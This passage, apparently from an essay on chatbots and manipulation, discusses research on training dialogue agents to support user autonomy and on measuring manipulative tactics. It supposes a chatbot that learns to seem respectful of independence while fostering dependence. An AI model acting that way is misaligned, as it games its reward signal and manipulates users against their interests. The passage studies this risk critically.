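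Others build the limit into a chatbot's objective. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, score replies with a measure that rewards helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, and penalises dependency and coercion. Their method scored slightly higher on this measure than ordinary preference training and was about as supportive. But an estimate of a user's autonomy drawn from a conversation is another sign, and a chatbot might learn to sound respectful of people's independence while making them rely on it more.

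A ban on changing people in any way would rule out too much, including teaching, therapy and honest argument. It would also have ruled out the programme that made the women in Andhra Pradesh discontented, and would leave adaptive preferences as they are.

It seems better to limit the methods a system uses to change people than to limit how much it changes them. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view. They don't count a change in behaviour as harmful in itself, but ask whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and decisions changed. A limit on lies and hidden pressure would still let a chatbot tell a user that her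 flight isn't booked, even though the news will spoil her evening and may earn a thumbs-down.
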